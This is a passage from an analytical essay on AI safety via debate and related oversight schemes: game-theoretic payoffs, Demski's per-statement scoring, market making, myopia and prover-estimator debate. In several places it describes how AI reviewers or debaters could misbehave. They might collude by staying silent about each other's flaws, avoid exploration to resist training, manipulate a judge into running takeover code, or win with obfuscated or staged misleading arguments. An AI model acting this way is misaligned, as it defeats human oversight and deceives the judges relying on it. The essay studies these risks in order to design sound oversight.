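In theory, stopping after a fixed number of rounds would help if both agents know the number. Neither has anything to lose by reporting in the last round, so both report. Since both will report then anyway, neither has a reason to stay silent in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. However, trained agents may not reason this way, and developers rarely want a review process with a known end.

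### Why a fixed total removes the gain

Each report in the model adds g to the reviewer's payoff and takes b from the other agent. If g is less than b, a report lowers the pair's total payoff. If g equals b, a report only moves reward from one agent to the other, so the game is constant-sum, with payoffs that always add up to 2b. The condition for stable silence then becomes d ≥ 1, which no agent that discounts the future can meet. With b = g = 10, an agent that breaks the silence earns 20 in that round. The other agent then reports forever, but the threat of this is no deterrent, because mutual reporting pays 10 a round, the same as mutual silence.

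Rewarding reviewers more than b would be too much, because two agents could then gain by leaving flaws for each other to find. With g = 12, they would each get 12 per round, compared with 10 each for sound work. By the same kind of calculation, grim-trigger strategies can sustain this arrangement if d is at least b/g, or about 0.83.

The result for g = b follows from the folk theorem, which describes the average payoffs that players can obtain in equilibrium when a game repeats forever and they are sufficiently patient. *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (2020) gives a version in which every equilibrium gives each player at least its minmax payoff, the lowest payoff that the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can. Conversely, if a combination of payoffs meets this condition and the players can produce it by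 mixing outcomes of the single game, some equilibrium yields it. In the review model, the minmax payoff is g, since an agent whose work the other always rejects can still earn g by reporting.

For g = 4, the theorem therefore permits outcomes ranging from mutual reporting, which gives each player 4, to mutual silence, which gives each player 10, but it does not predict which will occur. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) points out that the theorem establishes only that players can reach these equilibria. Evidence that agents settle into silence has to come from experiments.

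With two players and a fixed total, the range shrinks to a single point. Kovařík and Carey use a standard result that all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give the players the same expected payoffs. The two minmax payoffs then add up to the whole total, so neither player can get more than its minmax payoff unless the other gets less, which no equilibrium allows. However often the game repeats, there is nothing for the players to gain jointly. (If players cared only about their long-run average, silence at g = b could still survive as a tie, because a single round would count for nothing. It would not pay them any more than reporting does.)

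This protection fails with three or more players, because two of them can spare each other and split what they take from the third. It also requires the fixed total to include everything that affects the agents' payoffs. Suppose that g = b = 10 but writing a report lowers the reviewer's payoff by 1, perhaps because training penalises long outputs. The net reward for a report is then 9, and silence becomes stable again at d ≥ 0.9.

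Training must also find the behaviour that earns more reward. In a constant-sum debate, a debater that stays silent about a flaw gives up reward, so reinforcement learning should correct the silence once the debater tries speaking up. But a model might deliberately avoid trying, which researchers call exploration hacking. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a major gap in the case for debate, because researchers know little about how to prevent it. Two debaters that both avoid speaking up could therefore keep colluding even though the game gives neither an incentive to.

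### Different goals and different beliefs

The fixed total applies to the payoffs that developers assign, but a trained model may pursue something else. In a hypothetical from one reply to Kovařík, a judge announces the winner by pressing a button, which sends a current through a wire. The button press and the current always occur together during training, so the reward cannot distinguish a model that seeks one from a model that seeks the other. One debater might learn to seek the button press, and its opponent might learn to prevent the current. Their goals conflict as long as the button works, but if they persuade the judge to cut the wire and then press the button, both get what they seek.

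Differences in belief can also lead players to cooperate, even when their goals are exactly opposed. Suppose two debaters share a total payoff of 1 and each expects 0.5 from an ordinary debate. One is 90% sure that a physical constant is above some threshold, and the other is 90% sure that it is below. If they can get the judge to decide the debate by measuring the constant, each expects 0.9. Their expected payoffs then add up to 1.8, although the actual payoffs will still add up to 1. Both debaters would welcome this verdict, even though it has nothing to do with the quality of their answers. They must still disagree after learning what the other thinks, which can happen if they started from different prior probabilities. Kovařík accepted the point and offered a simpler case, in which a person believes that something is chocolate, an enemy believes that it is poison, and the two happily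 cooperate to get the person to eat it.

He answered the wider objection by separating three problems that a working debate has to solve:

- Each debater's only final goal must be to get the judge to select it by using words.
- Debaters with that goal must try to show that their own answer is better, without working together to win reward for both or manipulating the judge.
- Debaters that argue in this way must convince people only of safe and useful things.

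Kovařík regarded the button case as a failure to give a model the right goal, which is a problem for any advanced AI system, whether or not it debates. In his view, developers who count on an opposing debater to contain a model with the wrong goal have already made a mistake. They can reasonably rely on the opponent for the other two problems. His argument for opposed payoffs is about how debaters with the right goal behave.

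This seems a fair division, but the protection then depends on solving an open problem. A reward-seeking model, which cares only about the grader's reward, is more likely to exploit a judge's errors. Unexpectedly, it is also closer to the single-minded debater that the argument requires.

Kovařík suggested dealing with differences in belief by using identical copies of one model. Copies start with the same beliefs and goals, so they have little to bet on unless they diverge during the debate. He could not see how they would diverge, though he admitted that this was not a strong argument. Copies are also equally capable, but the contest may still be uneven because some false claims are easier to make than to refute.

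Debaters that are copies of the same model bring a different risk, because they share any goal that concerns the world rather than their own victory. If training leaves the model with a slight preference for people to adopt some policy, both copies have it, and each may hold back objections to the policy. Developers would then do better with debaters whose biases differ.

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) analyses a case in which differing biases help. Two agents observe the right value for an action, but each prefers an action that is off by its own private bias. The developers do not know the biases, but they know that the two point in opposite directions, and they know a rule by which one determines the other. They make each agent's reward depend on the difference between the two actions. In equilibrium, this difference reveals both biases,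 and the reward cancels them almost completely. For example, with biases of +3 and −3, each agent would miss the right value by 3 if left alone. One version of the reward brings both within 0.3 of it, and stronger versions bring them closer.

For equal and opposite biases, the formula in the paper reduces to a penalty on disagreement. This penalty has no effect when both agents have a bias of +3, because they already agree. Bergemann and colleagues likewise warn that penalising disagreement may only lead agents to choose the same fixed action. The construction also requires knowing the rule that links the biases, which developers who train two different models are unlikely to know. The paper leaves open how to design the rewards when the biases can vary freely.

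### Fully opposed debaters and the truth

Two debaters can also endanger the judge without cooperating. In *The "AI Debate" Debate*, Michael Cohen (2020) worried that each debater has an incentive to trick the human operator into running code that takes over and settles the debate in its favour. He compared the debaters to two equally good basketball players shooting at one hoop from opposite sides, each trying to score first. Their shots sometimes collide above the rim, but if the shots are not too hard, one of the players will probably score. As an invented example, if an opponent blocks 95% of such attempts, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds.

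One reply to Kovařík was more hopeful, arguing that a debater able to protect the judge from manipulation would have every reason to do so, and that extreme outcomes may be easier to prevent than to cause. Cohen preferred not to rely on this. He proposed sealing the human judge in a room for the whole debate and ending the debate when the judge leaves. The debaters would then have no incentive to influence anything outside the room, because the result would be settled before any code could run.

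Even a judge who reasons perfectly and is immune to manipulation can reach the wrong answer. Kovařík and Carey show this with a simple model in which the world is a long list of facts and the debaters take turns revealing one each. The judge can check any fact, so lying is pointless. After N turns per side, the judge makes the best estimate possible from the revealed facts, and the debater whose answer is closer to it wins. If the question depends on at most N facts, optimal play leads to the truth, because either debater can reveal all of those facts alone.

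The result can fail if there is even one more relevant fact than the honest debater has turns. Suppose each side has five turns, and the true answer is "yes" because six separate conditions all hold. The judge starts out almost certain that each condition fails. The honest debater can establish only five of them, and its opponent spends its turns on irrelevant facts, so the judge still concludes "no". The opponent stays silent about the sixth condition for its own benefit, so this failure involves no cooperation.

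Another hard case is a debate about whether an odd or even number of six switches is on, when each switch is equally likely to be on or off. The judge's estimate stays at 50% until all six switches are known, and either debater can keep it there by revealing none of them, because the other has only five turns. If the judge instead expects most switches to be off, each one that turns out to be on can swing the judge from near certainty in one answer to near certainty in the other. Debaters can also stall by raising an unlikely problem with an equally unlikely solution, which forces the other side to use a turn explaining the solution.

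Based on the model, developers could test a debate without knowing the truth by running it twice, with the speaking order reversed the second time. If the judge's final estimate changes, the largest possible error under optimal play is at least half the change. But an unchanged estimate is not evidence of success. In the examples with six conditions and six equally likely switches, reversing the order doesn't change the estimate, and the judge is wrong both times.

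Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, go further and reject opposed payoffs. They point out that a competitive debate can settle into a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the debaters' messages carry no information about the answer. In their alternative, each debater supplies evidence the other has missed, admits when the other is right and flags weaknesses in its own claims. To test this, they had pairs of different language models look for mistakes in GPT-4's answers, using a score that gives extra weight to catching every mistake. Over ten runs with each of four pairs, the collaborative version beat competitive debate by 12 to 37 points out of 100. The competitive debaters often misrepresented the task's requirements and made overconfident claims.

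Their third design, which asked the debaters to reach a consensus, also beat competitive debate, but strong models tended to abandon correct judgements when paired with weaker ones. This resembles the loss of criticism that Kovařík feared from shared rewards, and it occurred without any training.

These results are good evidence about how to prompt models that are already fairly cooperative. They are much weaker evidence about payoffs, because Chen and colleagues gave the debaters instructions and did not train them on rewards. The theoretical comparison is also uneven, because it sets the worst equilibrium of competitive debate against the best equilibrium of collaborative debate. The ideal collaborative payoff is the amount of information that a message adds about the true answer. Developers can calculate this only if they know the true answer or have a proxy for it, and the debaters could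 exploit a proxy together.

Training may override instructions that conflict with the reward. In one version of their experiment, Kenton and colleagues told a critic to confirm correct solutions but rewarded it only for votes against the solution. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when it raised the same objections and quibbles as a critic whose prompt matched its reward.

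## Scoring each statement separately: honest and dishonest equilibria

Like Kovařík, Abram Demski sees debate as a way to expose hidden flaws, but he concluded that the debaters' payoffs should not add up to a fixed total. His proposal in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* assumes that every bad argument has a defeater, including every bad defeater. So if a debater attacks a sound plan with a misleading objection, someone can explain what is misleading about it, and if the next reply distorts that explanation, someone can expose that too.

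Demski defends this assumption in the same way as the "no indescribable hellworld" hypothesis. Both have the weakness that an explanation may exist but be too long for the judge to follow.

### Points for each statement

One debater opens with a proposal, and the two take turns. The debate ends when neither side has more to say, or at random after any turn. After each turn, the judge considers only the new statement and assumes that nobody will refute it. If the new statement appears to defeat the previous one decisively, the debater who made it gains 1 point and the other loses 2. A concession or an unconvincing statement earns nothing. Points accumulate over the debate, and the judge never names an overall winner.

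In Demski's example, a person asks what to do with a $100 bill they have found. The first AI suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move to an apartment that does not allow pets, and suggests taking donuts to work instead. This convinces the judge, so the second AI gains 1 point and the first loses 2. The first AI replies that a friend called Sally would take the kitten, and that the person's health-conscious colleagues would hardly touch the donuts. The judge accepts this as well and the second AI concedes, which leaves both on −1.

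Every successful attack lowers the debaters' combined score by one point, so that score is highest when neither attacks. Kovařík warned about this kind of payoff. Demski accepted it because he wanted debaters to concede when they are beaten. If the judge gives only a single verdict at the end, a losing debater risks no further loss by trying one more dishonest argument. Under Demski's rule, each dishonest argument can lose the debater more points, however badly the debate has gone so far.

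Judging each statement on its merits limits which questions the debate can settle. In the prime-counting example, the judge provisionally accepts claims about enormous ranges of numbers because an opponent would have challenged a false one. Demski did not want to rely on the opponent for this, since early in training it often would not challenge false claims. His argument therefore covers only questions in something like NP, where the judge can check the supporting argument directly. To cover harder questions, he suggested freezing a trained pair of debaters and letting the judge consult them on subquestions while the next pair trains.

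### When an attack is worth making

Suppose a debater has a convincing attack on the last statement. Let s be the probability that the debate stops before the opponent can answer, and r the probability that the opponent, given a turn, produces a convincing answer. The attack earns 1 point at once and costs 2 points with probability (1 − s)r. Looking one reply ahead, it is worth

1 − 2(1 − s)r.

Conceding is worth 0, so the debater should attack only if r is below 1/(2(1 − s)). With a 10% chance of stopping, the threshold is about 56%. An attack that the opponent is certain to answer is then worth −0.8, so conceding is better.

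With a penalty of 1 instead of 2, the attack is worth 1 − (1 − s)r, which is never negative because (1 − s)r cannot exceed 1. Even if every attack that can be answered is answered (r = 1), attacking is worth s, the chance of having the last word, so nobody concedes.

More generally, a penalty of c makes a certain-to-fail attack worth 1 − c(1 − s), which is negative only if s is below 1 − 1/c. Under Demski's rule, the chance of stopping after each turn must therefore be below one half to deter such attacks. A larger penalty would discourage more dishonest attacks, but also more honest ones. With c = 5 and s = 10%, a debater with a genuine defeater does better to stay silent if its opponent has more than a 22% chance of giving a convincing answer, whether or not that answer is honest.

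The judge may also reject the attack itself. If the judge accepts it with probability q, and r is now the overall probability of a convincing reply, attacking is worthwhile only if q is greater than 2(1 − s)r. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of honest attacks and 30% of dishonest ones, and accepts replies at the same rates. With s = 10%, answering a lie with the truth is worth 0.8 − 0.54 = 0.26, while answering the truth with a lie is worth 0.3 − 1.44 = −1.14. Both figures favour honesty. If the rates are 60% and 40% instead, exposing a lie is worth 0.6 − 0.72 = −0.12, so the debater lets the lie stand even though the judge is still more likely to accept the truth than a lie.

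Demski summarised the condition by saying that lying must be more than twice as hard as telling the truth. He added that lies vary in difficulty, so a general argument would have to compare the easiest lie with the hardest true refutation.

### Why honesty is only one of the equilibria

In an honest equilibrium, debaters make only sound arguments and concede when they have none. This equilibrium can hold even if every sound argument has a pseudo-defeater, an attack that convinces the judge even though the argument is sound. An honest opponent concedes to a real defeater but answers a pseudo-defeater with a real defeater on the next turn, so only real defeaters are safe to use.

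Dishonest conventions can be just as stable. Suppose, to take the simplest case, that every true statement has exactly one convincing reply, which is false, and every false statement has exactly one, which is true. The chance of stopping is again 10%. All three of these conventions are then equilibria:

| Convention | Response to a true opening | Response to a false opening | Opening that pays best |
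|---|---|---|---|
| Both debaters attack only false statements | Concession | Attack | True |
| Both debaters attack only true statements | Attack | Concession | False |
| The opener answers every attack; the other debater never attacks | Concession | Concession | Either |

Under each convention, a debater that attacks when it should concede expects an answer, so the attack is worth −0.8. The third convention is perhaps the most worrying, because the second debater knows the opening is false and has a true defeater for it, but says nothing.

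Demski compared the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a player gains 1 point by taking 2 from the other. The comparison is loose, since the debaters take turns and either can end its losses by conceding. If both attacked whenever they could, a debate with a 10% chance of stopping at each turn would contain ten attacks on average, and the pair would lose 10 points in total. A debater that does not trust its opponent therefore has good reason to concede immediately.

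Debaters that follow any of these conventions produce the same record: one statement, an immediate concession and no points for either side. Developers cannot tell from this record whether the opening statement was sound. They also get little training data from the later stages of debate, where models would have to practise refuting dishonest objections.

Demski thought one advantage of letting both debaters be honest was that developers who could detect lying inside a model could penalise it in both. When debaters must defend different answers, one usually has to argue for a worse answer, so a penalty for lying would punish that debater for playing its assigned role. Demski's rule would lose this advantage if developers required each debater to give an answer before conceding, because the second debater might then have to lie.

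Pseudo-defeaters also arise in practice. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trained a verifier to grade mathematical proofs and rewarded it for matching experts' scores. When a proof was flawed, the verifier could earn full reward by giving the right score while describing flaws that did not exist. *DeepSeekMath-V2* therefore trained a second model to check whether the reported flaws were real and justified the score, and used its feedback to train the verifier. This applies Demski's idea of defeating bad defeaters at one level, though in mathematics, where an expert can usually settle whether a flaw is real.

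### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in reply to the essay that the unusual scoring solved nothing. His argument was that if honest arguments eventually reach a statement with no convincing reply, and the debate is long enough to get there, the honest side has the last word. A verdict at the end, with scores that add up to a fixed total, is then enough to make honesty the only equilibrium.

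Demski answered that a debater faced with a true answer would not concede if the two debaters' scores had a fixed total. If every statement has some convincing reply, the debater can keep attacking and win whenever it speaks last, whereas conceding guarantees a loss. Shah pointed out that this describes only the debater left with the worse answer. The debater who speaks first can still do no better than tell the truth, and developers can use that debater's answer. Demski agreed that such an equilibrium exists but called it extremely weak, since the second debater does just as well by lying.

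Shah also thought the double penalty made matters worse. The first debater can open with a lie, and the second will concede because, if it refuted the lie honestly, the first might answer dishonestly and the second would lose 2 points. This is the third convention in the table. If the total score were fixed, the second debater would at least have a reason to object.

His most general objection is that if every argument has a defeater, including every honest one, no scoring rule that depends on a judge's verdicts can make honesty the unique equilibrium. The debaters learn only which statements convince the judge and which replies overturn them. On Demski's assumptions, honest arguments differ from dishonest ones in that at least some honest ones have no defeater, and that difference disappears in this worst case. Swapping "true" and "false" throughout the simple example doesn't change the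 game, so any rule that supports one convention also supports the other. Shah suspected that debaters would settle into either a statement followed by a concession or an endless exchange of arbitrary rebuttals won by whoever speaks last.

Demski accepted this and added a note to the essay calling his analysis "pretty weird" and conceding that he had given little argument for payoffs without a fixed total. Shah also withdrew his claim that Demski's assumptions imply that every correct answer has a supporting tree of steps that a person can verify. Demski's counterexample was the question of what Plato ate for lunch two days before meeting Socrates. The answer might be fish, but no argument could now establish it.

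Demski still hoped that training would favour honesty even where the equilibria do not. He supposed that a sufficiently intelligent opponent could find a convincing reply to any claim, but that honest replies are easier to find. Debaters would then get good at honest refutation early in training. A debater that later drifted slightly towards lying would lie badly and lose points. To gain from lying, it would have to learn the whole skill in a single training update. Demski also saw that this hope undermines his scoring rule. If convincing lies are hard to find, a losing debater cannot go on arguing forever, so the double penalty is unnecessary.

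Shah's argument seems decisive about equilibria. Demski's remaining hope depends on which of two skills models learn first, which only training experiments can show. That hope is weakest for very capable debaters, because longer training and wider search uncover more of the rare lies that convince a judge.

### Rules that break the symmetry

The worst case disappears if the judge is reliable about sufficiently simple questions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol in which honesty is a dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the opponent does. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states which are true. Bob either shows that a few errors among them would overturn her conclusion, in which case she loses, or picks one subclaim to continue with. At the end, a person judges a single simple claim.

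Suppose Alice's conclusion holds if most papers in a field support it, and she says that two thirds do. If she is wrong about the majority, she must have miscounted at least a sixth of all the papers as supporting it. If Bob picks one at random from the papers she counts as support, he has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false claim. A lie is very unlikely to survive repeated debates. The proof treats the person's answers to the final questions as correct by definition, so a debate over a false claim eventually reaches a question where only the true answer convinces the person. The proof also requires conclusions that can hold even if some of the evidence is wrong.

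A judge might also exploit the fact that one side has more good evidence. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) studies how to choose a winner when each debater cares only about winning. In one of its examples, a politician is more impressed by evidence from countries whose names have seven letters. The length of a country's name is irrelevant to the economic question, but an economist with more examples is more likely to have one that qualifies. If a tenth of examples qualify, an economist with twenty has an 88% chance of having at least one, compared with 41% for an economist with five. The rule would directly reward Demski's supposed advantage for honesty, as long as the debaters cannot make up examples.

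Other designs don't rely on a judge's verdict. In *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026), two agents with zero-sum scores predict the consequences of possible actions. Under the paper's conditions, in every Nash equilibrium both agents predict honestly about the chosen action. Shah's objection does not apply because the scores depend on the real outcome, but developers must be able to wait for that outcome and measure it.

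Peer prediction scores an agent's answers against those of other agents. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) proves that, under one such method, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher payoff. In Demski's game, by contrast, honest and dishonest conventions all give a payoff of zero.

A good equilibrium can still be hard to reach. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) examines a simpler method that rewards agents for giving the same report. In typical cases the informative equilibrium is unstable. If agents start to say "high" slightly too often, each agent gets a higher reward by matching the others than by reporting accurately, so they drift until everyone gives the same report regardless of the evidence.

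### Market making

In *AI safety via market making* (2020), Evan Hubinger proposed a design with a single persuader. One model, the predictor, estimates what the human judge will believe at the end of the procedure. A second model, the trader, writes arguments that move this estimate as far as possible in either direction. The two repeat this until the estimate stops changing. The judge then reads all the arguments and gives a final view.

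When asked whether to buy the kitten, the predictor might begin with a 70% chance that the judge will say yes. The trader mentions the possible move, and the estimate falls to 30%. The trader then mentions Sally, and it rises to 60%, which matches the judge's final view. Training rewards the trader for moves of 40 and 30 points, and penalises the predictor for being 10 and then 30 points away from the final view. With enough training, the predictor should anticipate both arguments and estimate 60% at the start. The developers then keep the predictor and discard the trader. For open questions, the predictor gives a probability to each possible answer.

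The name comes from prediction markets. Suppose a share pays $1 if the judge's final answer is yes, and its price is 50 cents. Someone who knows an argument that would raise the chance of a yes to 80% can buy shares, present the argument and hold shares worth 80 cents each. If traders are free to do this and the price stays at 50 cents, they probably have no argument that would move it.

Thus, if the predictor is accurate and the trader is good at finding persuasive arguments, a stable estimate is what the judge would believe after hearing the trader's arguments, and no single further argument would change it much. In principle, this covers every potentially convincing position, whereas a debate covers only the two that the debaters defend.

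None of this guarantees that the belief is true. If false arguments persuade the judge more than true ones, the predictor learns to forecast the false belief. Hubinger hoped to reduce this risk by including a copy of the trader with each argument it wrote. A later trader could question that copy, expose a lie and earn a reward for moving the estimate back. But a commenter on his post described a message that persuades the judge to read no further, so later corrections would have no effect. Another asked how the predictor would handle asking an educated person in 1690 a question such as whether liberal democracy is a good idea. People have argued about that for centuries without settling it, so the judge's view at the end of any practical procedure may be close to arbitrary.

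The estimate may not settle. Suppose the trader has one turn left and one good argument, which would raise the judge's belief from 20% to 80%. If the predictor expects the argument and says 80%, the trader can move the estimate by 60 points by staying silent. If the predictor expects silence and says 20%, the trader gains as much by making the argument. The only equilibrium is for the trader to choose at random and the predictor to say 50%, which is 30 points off whether or not the trader speaks.

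Shah made a similar objection using a trader that reveals coin flips. If a predictor always reported the right total, the trader would get no reward, so it would do better by being unpredictable. Hubinger replied that a trader which randomises for this reason is considering how its habits affect the predictor, and so is looking beyond the immediate effect of its argument. In the one-turn example, however, silence and speech are both rewarded immediately, so the estimate can be unstable even if the trader does not look ahead.

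Shah also doubted that the judge could handle long calculations. If the judge can add only two numbers at a time, a debate can add up a long list in a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of the list's length, but market making needs roughly one step per number because the judge has no reason to trust the trader's subtotals. Hubinger suggested letting arguments include the predictor's answers to smaller questions. Shah replied that this could be circular. The predictor might support "8 − 5 = 2" by quoting its answer that 2 + 5 = 8, and support that by quoting its answer that 8 − 5 = 2.

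Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) tried a simplified version on GPT, Qwen and Llama models in *From Competition to Coordination*. They prompted the same model to play both roles, without training it, and compared its final judgement with its first one on five sets of questions. Average accuracy rose by 6 to 10 percentage points for the Qwen models. For the GPT and Llama models, it rose by up to 5 points on four sets and fell by about 1 point on the fifth. Some individual models lost more than 3 points on a set.

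This provides little evidence about Hubinger's proposal, because the predictor revised its own opinion instead of forecasting a human's, and some of the gain may have come from giving it more chances to think. Gho and colleagues also treated an estimate as settled once its last three values were within 20 points of each other, and they did not test deceptive traders.

### Training for the immediate effect

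Hubinger wanted both models to be myopic, meaning that each optimizes only the immediate effect of its current output. A trader that plans ahead can earn more by controlling the order of its evidence. Suppose all the evidence together would move an estimate from 50% to 90%. Presenting it all at once earns 40 points. If the trader presents the misleading part first, the estimate falls to 10%, and the rest of the evidence then raises it to 90%, for a total of 40 + 80 = 120 points. The judge may end up with the same estimate, but the trader has an incentive to mislead it along the way and may run out of turns before correcting the false impression.

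Katja Grace had earlier suggested paying a liar whenever their information changes your mind. Christiano concluded that this would not work because a liar who plans ahead would release information in tiny pieces. Hubinger accepted the need for myopia because he thought most other safety proposals also require some form of it. A debater has to plan within a debate but must not sacrifice one debate to gain in another, so developers have to find out how far ahead it plans. With a myopic trader, they only need to detect whether it plans beyond the current step at all, which Hubinger expected to be easier. Demski's rule comes close to this single-step case, since the score for a statement depends only on the judge's reaction to it and to the next reply.

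Training a model on immediate rewards does not ensure that it thinks myopically. *Open Problems with Myopia* (Xu and Hubinger, 2021) describes a button that gives an agent 1 point now and takes 10 points from the agent in the next episode. A myopic agent should press it. But if the agent believes that its predecessor reasons exactly as it does, it expects −9 from pressing, since its predecessor presumably pressed too, and 0 from refraining. It therefore refrains, even though it doesn't care about any other agent's reward.

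Uncertainty about one's own position can have the same effect. In one of their examples, two players earn 1 point each if both cooperate and lose 1 point each if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 2 and the other loses 1. A selfish player never does worse by defecting. But if there is a 50% chance that the players' actions get swapped, defecting against a cooperator earns 0.5 on average, less than the 1 point for cooperating, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Two debaters that are copies of one model might be in a similar position if neither can predict which side's reward it will receive.

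Training may remove much of this cooperation. Redwood Research (2026), an AI safety organisation, argues that training will select against giving up reward in the current episode to benefit other episodes, because a model that does so will receive less reinforcement. Demski likewise thought that people who fear collusion treat training too much like a human negotiation. If each update rewards only the immediate gain from defecting, models should learn to defect. According to a later comment on *Open Problems with Myopia*, this is true of ordinary reinforcement learning, but developers may favour collusion if they compare whole policies and keep the ones that score best.

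The predictor can be non-myopic in a different way, by influencing what the judge believes so that its own estimate comes true. It can do this if the judge sees the estimate or the trader quotes it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a training process that never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its deployed predictions. Developers can still veto dangerous outputs at deployment. The paper argues that serious harm would usually require many false safety judgements that all fit one cover story, and that this kind of training is unlikely to produce a predictor that makes such judgements.

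For agents that carry out long tasks, *MONA* (2025) describes a compromise in which developers train each step on its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The agent gains nothing from setting up a trick that earns reward many steps later, unless the overseer approves of the setup. It can still exploit the overseer's errors within a single step, which *MONA* describes as easier to address. Shah, who worked on the method at Google DeepMind, thought developers could use it in production almost immediately. But it lowers performance, and he saw no point in accepting that loss while ordinary training aligned models well enough.

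## Obfuscated arguments and the prover-estimator protocol

The scoring rules discussed so far reward a debater for exposing a flaw, which helps only if the debater can find it. In *Debate update* (2020), Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported that debaters often can't. They had tested debate on physics questions with human debaters and judges, changing the rules whenever the dishonest side found a way to win. For example, when dishonest debaters dodged questions, the researchers made both sides state explicit claims and then argue about one of them. Letting debaters give probabilities created another problem, because picking the better answer each time rewarded overconfidence. If the honest estimate is 98%, a debater who says 99.99% looks better 98% of the time. The researchers solved this with a scoring rule that gives debaters the highest score, on average, for stating their true estimates.

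Barnes and Christiano found no solution to the problem of obfuscated arguments. Such an argument has many steps, a few of which are false. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which steps are false.

### Flaws that neither side can find

A simple example of an obfuscated argument concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number designed to be hard to factor. Standard tests quickly show that it is not prime. A dishonest debater who wants to deny this picks a number X and claims both that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but a debater who could always tell which one as the ranges narrowed could factor the number. The honest debater can reply only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the primality test works.

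Barnes and Christiano did not expect this trick to fool a judge. The honest debater could explain that checking a proof is much easier than factoring a huge number, so failing to find an error in the proof is stronger evidence than failing to factor the number. They had more trouble with physics, where they could build obfuscated arguments for every question they studied. To build one, a debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if their answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and supports the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After enough repetitions, a debater with a wrong answer has usually collected several false but plausible premises, without having to know which ones are false.

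An honest argument, in which every step the judge checks is correct, can look much like an obfuscated one, in which almost every step is correct. Some of the honest physics arguments needed dozens of steps, and an error in any one of a large number of them could have undermined the conclusion. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single step, a requirement that Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

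Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them is false, and the judge has time to check one at random. The check finds the false step 0.1% of the time, so if the judge accepts every argument that survives it, a dishonest debater wins 99.9% of debates. If the judge instead rejects all long arguments, honest debaters lose whenever the truth needs a long argument. Constant-sum payoffs remove a critic's incentive to keep quiet about a flaw, but they do not help here because the critic already wants to expose the flaw and cannot locate it.

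The finding also narrows the range of problems that debate can solve in theory. Debaters with unlimited computing power can settle any problem in PSPACE. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters limited to polynomial time can be trusted only on problems in the class MA, which is roughly NP with a checker that may use random numbers. In practice, a judge could trust an argument only if it was short enough to search for errors or robust enough to tolerate a few.

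### How the protocol works

Prover-estimator debate, which Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed in 2025, builds on the second possibility. The critic only has to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true, rather than find the flaw. A July 2026 revision, with three more authors, corrects an error in the main theorem. The rules below come from the revision. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator.

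1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives his probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. This also fixes his probability for each subclaim on its own.
4. The protocol draws one combination at random from Bob's distribution and works out whether it would make the original claim true. This tests whether Bob's new estimates agree with his earlier one.
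5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2 with that subclaim as the new claim. At the last level, a human judge decides whether the claim is true.

Let p be Bob's earlier probability for the current claim. Let v be 1 if the draw (or, at the last level, the judge) makes the claim true, and 0 otherwise. Let s be +1 if Alice said that p was too low, −1 if she said it was too high, and 0 if she accepted it. Alice then receives

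rᵏ × s × (v − p),

and Bob loses the same amount. The level k counts down from d to 0, and r is a fraction that the developers choose, so later rounds carry more weight and the judge's round carries the most. Alice also receives an opening payment of rᵈ⁺¹ if a random draw from Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer. Bob pays that too, so the game is zero-sum.

In an invented example, the question is whether at least two of three studies support a drug. All three do, and Alice answers yes. With one level of subclaims (d = 1) and r = ½, the opening payment is ¼, the consistency check has weight ½ and the judge's check has weight 1.

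If Bob honestly says 100%, Alice receives 0.25 and nothing more. If he says 40% instead, the opening payment is worth 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10 to Alice on average. She then says that 40% is too low and lists the three studies as subclaims. If Bob tells the truth about them, the implied answer is yes, and Alice receives 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.30 for the inconsistency.

Bob can avoid that payment by lying consistently. He gives a 40% chance that all three studies support the drug, and a 20% chance to each of the three cases in which only one does. These probabilities still imply a 40% chance that a majority support the drug, so he loses nothing on average from the consistency check. But they also imply a 60% chance that any given study supports it. Alice can pick any study, say that 60% is too low, and receive 0.40 when the judge reads the study.

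| Alice's average payoff | Bob is honest | Bob lies, then tells the truth | Bob lies consistently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening payment | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Consistency check | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Judge's check | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Bob loses least by being honest. The same is true in deeper debates. If Bob lies about the main claim, the lie must end either when he switches to the truth or when the judge looks, and the rising weights ensure that Alice then gains more than she had lost.

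### Stable and unstable arguments

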